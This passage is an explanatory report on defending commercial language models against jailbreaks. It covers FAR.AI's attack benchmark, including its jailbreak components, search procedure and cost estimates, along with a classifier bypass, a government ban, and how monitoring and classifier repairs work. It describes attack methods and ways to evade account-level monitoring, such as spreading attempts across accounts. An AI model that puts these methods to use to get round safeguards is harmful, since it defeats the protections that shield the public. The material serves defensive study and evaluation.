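This is why a high block rate can be misleading. On Llama 2, a probe blocked 514 of 800 jailbreak prompts, but the attack success rate hardly changed because the model would have refused most of them anyway. On Vicuna, four of the seven safeguards let almost all of the 800 prompts through to the model unchanged. A developer can check whether a new detector adds protection by running the same prompts through the system with and without it and comparing the answers that users would receive.

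A fair comparison also has to hold the false-positive rate constant, because a developer willing to accept more false positives could lower the existing detector's threshold. In the opening example, adding a second detector with overlapping errors reduced missed attacks from 10% to 6% and raised the false-positive rate from 1% to 1.4%. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the first detector alone would miss about 8% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1.4%. An improvement of about two percentage points would therefore have to justify the second detector's extra computation.

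## How have deployed defences held up, and how are they repaired?

Outsiders usually can't see how a company has combined its detectors with refusal training, but they can attack the finished service. In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, tried the same 1,500 attacks on four commercial models. It found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for two of them and none for the other two.

### The same attacks on four models

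Timm and colleagues built each attack in their tests from a stock of 67 components. A component might wrap the request in a story, claim some authority or change the encoding. Most came from published research and public forums. The team adapted them because companies tend to block exact copies of well-known jailbreaks, but the underlying idea often still works. The components allow more than 100 million combinations. A program picked 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

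The harmful requests covered chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological or nuclear weapons, explosives and cyberattacks. To save money, the team tested the combinations in three rounds, separately for each model and domain. A combination had to succeed on at least four of eight requests to reach the second round, and on at least half of 24 others to reach the third. The last round used all 72 requests in the domain. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 54 of them (75%).

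| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200, if one exists |

On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6% of the random ones. The expert seems to have exploited the same weaknesses as the random attacks, but more efficiently, since both tended to do best in the same domains (a correlation of 0.93). A newer model doesn't necessarily fix such weaknesses. Ten of the expert's combinations were universal for biology on the older Grok 4.3 and none were on Grok 4.5, but in each of the other four domains Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more.

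The ranking has some outside support. *AI Insights August 2026* (2026), from the security vendor F5, also ranks Fable 5 highest for security and Grok 4.5 lowest.

### What the price of a jailbreak means

The averages in the table are the amount the team spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. A real attacker needs only one, so Timm and colleagues also estimated what it would cost to find the first:

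cost = price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried × redundancy factor.

Suppose an attempt costs $0.05. The attacker tries each combination on eight requests, then tries the promising ones on another 95, enough to be fairly sure that they are universal. If one combination in ten is promising, the average is 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per combination. If one in 50 is universal, the attacker needs about 875 attempts, or $44. Without the quick trial, each combination would be tried on all 103 requests, and the cost would be about $258. The redundancy factor raises the estimate if the successful combinations are near-copies of each other, because ten versions of one trick are harder to find by chance than ten separate tricks.

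By this method, a universal jailbreak costs between $102 and $206 on Grok 4.5 and between $307 and $581 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain and excluding biology. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the results, gives a cost of only $24 for Grok in the cyberattack domain, which it calls the model's weakest. The $24 appears to be an average of the first kind, but by the second method, cyberattacks are the most expensive of Grok's four vulnerable domains. Both methods assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's software, and neither accounts for the risk of the attacker's account being suspended. The figures are therefore useful for comparing models, but they aren't what an ordinary attacker would pay.

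The $14,200 bound is even less informative, because it depends on how much testing the team did. When none of 1,000 random combinations works, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, and the team calculates the cost of searching from a rate of this kind. Another 1,000 failures would roughly double the bound, even if the model's defences stayed the same. The bound is the same for biology on Grok and Gemini, where random search also found nothing.

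The biology result may partly reflect errors by the grader. It missed 33% of successful answers in that domain, so a combination that worked on every request would score about 67% on average, below the 75% needed to count as universal. The miss rate must vary between attacks, since the team did find universal biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.3, but others may have gone uncounted. Grader error is less likely to explain the results of the two strongest models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, because people who read 200 answers that these models gave under attack found no successful jailbreaks.

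A more serious limitation is that all 1,500 attacks were static. Timm and colleagues left out methods that revise an attack in response to the model's answers because these need too many queries. They acknowledge that such methods can be particularly effective against the strongest models. The UK AI Security Institute reported in February 2026 that automated attacks could evade classifiers that companies had deployed. Timm and colleagues also tested only chat, not agents, and didn't check whether the harmful answers were correct.

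FAR.AI presents its test as a minimum standard. A model that passes may still be insecure, but failing means the developer's defences are weaker than those competitors already use. Timm and colleagues attribute the stronger results to more than a year of improvements to layered defences.

### A bypass and a ban

FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in the week of 13 July, about two weeks after Anthropic had repaired the model's classifiers under unusual pressure. Anthropic had released Fable 5 on 9 June together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards offered to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Fable 5's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (training a competing model on Claude's answers). Before the release, an outside bounty programme had found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, although the UK AI Security Institute had made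 progress towards one in a brief test.

On 12 June the US government applied export controls to both models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The order required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, wherever they were. Because the company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier.

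Anthropic considers the bypass minor. In its tests, less capable models such as Kimi K2.7 and GPT-5.5 found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. If those results are right, the bypass gave an attacker little that wasn't already available. The government evidently took the report more seriously, at least at first. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* and Poireault's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (2026) both rely on Anthropic for the technical assessment, so neither settles the dispute. Poireault's magazine had reported on 15 June that cybersecurity experts were urging the government to lift the ban.

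The comparison with weaker models is good evidence that the reported vulnerabilities gave attackers no special advantage. But it can't show whether the same prompting would have worked on harder targets, where Fable 5 has abilities that weaker models lack. After reviewing the evidence with Amazon and the government, Anthropic concluded that the technique exposed no such abilities.

The bypass is consistent with the earlier bounty result. The bounty participants had failed to find a *universal* jailbreak, while the Amazon technique, by Anthropic's account, unlocked only one kind of behaviour. Anthropic had also set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that an attacker who got slightly past the boundary would still be far from the most dangerous material. Anthropic places the Amazon bypass within or near this margin.

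In September, Anthropic announced in *Made with Fable 5.1* that users could use the new version to find software vulnerabilities, but not to develop exploits for them. Anthropic therefore now allows most of what the Amazon researchers had needed a bypass to obtain.

### What the 99% covers

Anthropic reports that the new classifier blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give some information, but not enough to help an attacker. The 99% figure applies to one known technique. If an attacker rewords the technique until something gets through, the attacker's success rate could be much higher, as with the adaptive attacks on other defences.

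An attacker who keeps trying may sometimes get through even without changing the technique. How much this matters depends on whether the answers they get are as unhelpful as Anthropic says, and on whether the company notices the failed attempts.

The repair also made the classifier flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic doesn't say how large the increase was, so readers can't tell how much the repair disrupted ordinary use. The Decoder notes that users had already found the first version too restrictive.

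Researchers at the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards from before and after the repair and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This supports the view that the original bypass was narrow, although Anthropic was reporting an assessment of its own product.

### From a report to a new classifier

A repair starts when someone finds an attack and reports it. Davies describes in *State of Jailbreaks* how his team at the UK AI Security Institute found attacks on OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 and on Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, then worked with the companies to fix them. FAR.AI gave the companies an unredacted version of its results before publishing. After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic opened a programme for cyber jailbreaks on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, and announced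 a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock.

The company then has to decide how urgent each report is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with four criteria:

- **capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, including weaker models
- **breadth:** how many different harmful tasks it works for
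- **ease of weaponisation:** how much effort it takes to turn the result into an attack
- **discoverability:** how easily someone else could find or obtain the technique

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass would score low on capability gain. A universal jailbreak that worked on the first try and was circulating on public forums would score high on at least the last three criteria. A shared scale might have helped in June, when the company and the government had no agreed way to describe how serious the report was. But developers have an interest in scoring their own products low, so it matters who assigns the scores.

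Next, the developer has to train the classifier to recognise the attack. Blocking only the reported prompt does little, because an attacker can reword it. Timm and colleagues recommend turning each discovered jailbreak into a template that can generate many versions for later tests. The developer can also train the classifier on these versions, much as Sharma and colleagues translated and paraphrased known attacks for the first Constitutional Classifiers. The classifier also needs new harmless examples that resemble the attack, or it may learn to flag the whole topic.

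Retraining changes the scores of old attacks and harmless text too, so the developer has to choose the threshold again and repeat the earlier tests. Here is an invented example:

| | Old classifier | New classifier, old threshold | New classifier, higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly reported attack blocked | 20% | 99% | 97% |
| Older attacks blocked | 95% | 96% | 92% |
| Harmless traffic flagged | 0.10% | 0.16% | 0.10% |

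With the old threshold, the new classifier stops the reported attack but flags 60% more harmless traffic. Raising the threshold removes the extra false alarms, but the classifier then misses 8% of the older attacks instead of 5%. If the developer had tested only the reported attack, both versions would have looked like clear improvements. In a real case, Tehabsim and colleagues found that new reference examples improved MTK's detection of one attack but weakened its detection of others.

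A shadow deployment, like the one Anthropic ran for its probe-based system, can measure false alarms before users notice them. If the result is acceptable, developers deploy the new classifier and add the newly reported attack to the collection for the next round of tests.

### Repairing false alarms

The same cycle can correct a classifier that blocks too much. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with nearly all biology questions blocked, to avoid delaying the model while it developed a more precise classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the repair in August. Over several weeks, the company rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe the harmless uses it should allow in more detail. It consulted experts inside and outside the company, generated new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. It then checked that the new classifier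 still generally flagged harmful content and research that could serve either medicine or weapons.

In Anthropic's tests, biology questions triggered a switch to a weaker model about 85% less often after the update. Most of the benefit should go to people asking about symptoms, laboratory results or schoolwork. The classifier still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for much professional research.

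Part of the 85% reduction in false positives comes from permitting more, and part from telling similar questions apart more accurately. Similarly, Anthropic says that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives, partly because finding vulnerabilities is no longer forbidden. A policy change can thus reduce the false-positive rate even if the detector hasn't improved. The 85% figure doesn't measure how well the classifier now resists attack, and Anthropic gives no matching figure for attacks missed before and after the change. Anthropic has since introduced a newer version of the model in *Claude Fable 5.2*.

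Such repairs depend on the company keeping control of the model. *Security Stress Test*, FAR.AI's study of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, points out that developers can't patch copies of an openly downloadable model after release. Once someone publishes a working jailbreak for such a model, people can use it indefinitely. The developer can protect its own hosted service with a new classifier, but anyone running a private copy can leave the classifier out.

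### Looking across an account's requests

An attacker searching for a jailbreak makes many failed attempts. On Grok 4.5, about one random combination in 16 was universal in at least one domain. FAR.AI's first round tested each combination with 40 harmful requests, so an attacker working the same way would send over 600 harmful requests, on average, before finding a universal jailbreak. A detector that scores each request separately might miss the successful ones, but a monitor that tracks the whole account can also use the hundreds of earlier requests.

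Counting flags across many requests can make a mediocre detector very useful against an attacker who has to keep trying. Suppose a detector flags 0.05% of harmless requests, and the company reviews any account with three or more flags in its last 200 requests. An ordinary user would average 0.1 false alarms over those requests, and if false alarms were independent, only about 1.5 accounts in 10,000 would reach three. An attacker who made 200 attempts, each with a 42% chance of detection, would average 84 flags.

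But false alarms are rarely independent. A virologist may spend all day asking questions that resemble forbidden ones. If the detector flagged 5% of them, that account would average ten flags in 200 requests and would almost certainly come up for review. An attacker can also spread the requests over many accounts. Splitting a task into innocent parts is harder to detect, because there may be no flags to count. The monitor then has to recognise that the parts belong together.

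To look for such patterns, a company has to store what its users write. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began keeping all traffic to models of this capability for 30 days, including business customers' traffic and requests made through other companies' cloud services. Its reasons included attacks spread across many requests, new jailbreaks and the need to identify false positives. Anthropic says it logs all human access to the stored data, deletes nearly all of it after 30 days and doesn't use it to train new models.

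Some customers can't accept this data retention, for instance because they handle confidential records. Anthropic plans to let businesses keep the data in cloud storage that they control, and says this will give them full privacy while still preventing misuse. Until the new system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 with no data retention. Anthropic then has much less history to search for attacks spread over several days, so it relies more on the detectors that check each request as it arrives.

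### What happens after a flag

The simplest response to a flagged request is to refuse it. This stops a harmful answer, but a user whose harmless question is flagged gets no answer either. A company that refuses flagged requests therefore needs a very low false-positive rate, such as the 0.05% of exchanges that Anthropic's probe-based system flagged on real traffic.

False alarms are less disruptive when a flagged request goes to a weaker model instead of being refused. At launch, Fable 5's classifiers switched users to Opus 4.8 in less than 5% of sessions on average, and notified them each time. Refusals at a rate close to 5% would have been much harder to justify. (The two rates aren't directly comparable, since a session can contain many exchanges and Fable 5's classifiers cover more subjects.) The switch is safe only if the weaker model can't give dangerous help with the same request,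 or has adequate safeguards of its own. By August, Fable 5 was sending flagged biology questions to Opus 5, which Anthropic says lacks Fable 5's level of biological capability.

Anthropic originally planned a different response to requests for help with developing competing AI models. In an announcement quoted by Willison (2026), it said it would keep Fable 5 in use but make it less effective without telling the user. It would do this by changing the prompt, altering the model's activations or adjusting a small part of its parameters. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

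Hidden interference has one advantage for a defender, because attackers learn less when they can't tell whether an attempt has triggered the detector. But users with harmless requests can't recognise or report a false alarm either. Understanding AI reports that critics also expected the interference to distort academic tests of the model. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage". Anthropic dropped the plan the day after the launch and openly switched affected users to Opus 4.8 instead.

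Human review suits cases where the context matters more than any single request, such as an account with repeated flags. A reviewer can dismiss the flags, warn the user or suspend the account. But even a careful reviewer may be unable to tell a vaccine researcher from someone pretending to be one.

Companies can check who the user is before deciding what to block. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved professionals access to models with more permissive biology safeguards, and Mythos 5 is available to selected organisations on similar terms. Legitimate specialists can then work without constant false alarms. However, approved accounts become more valuable to steal, so companies still have to monitor what people do with them.
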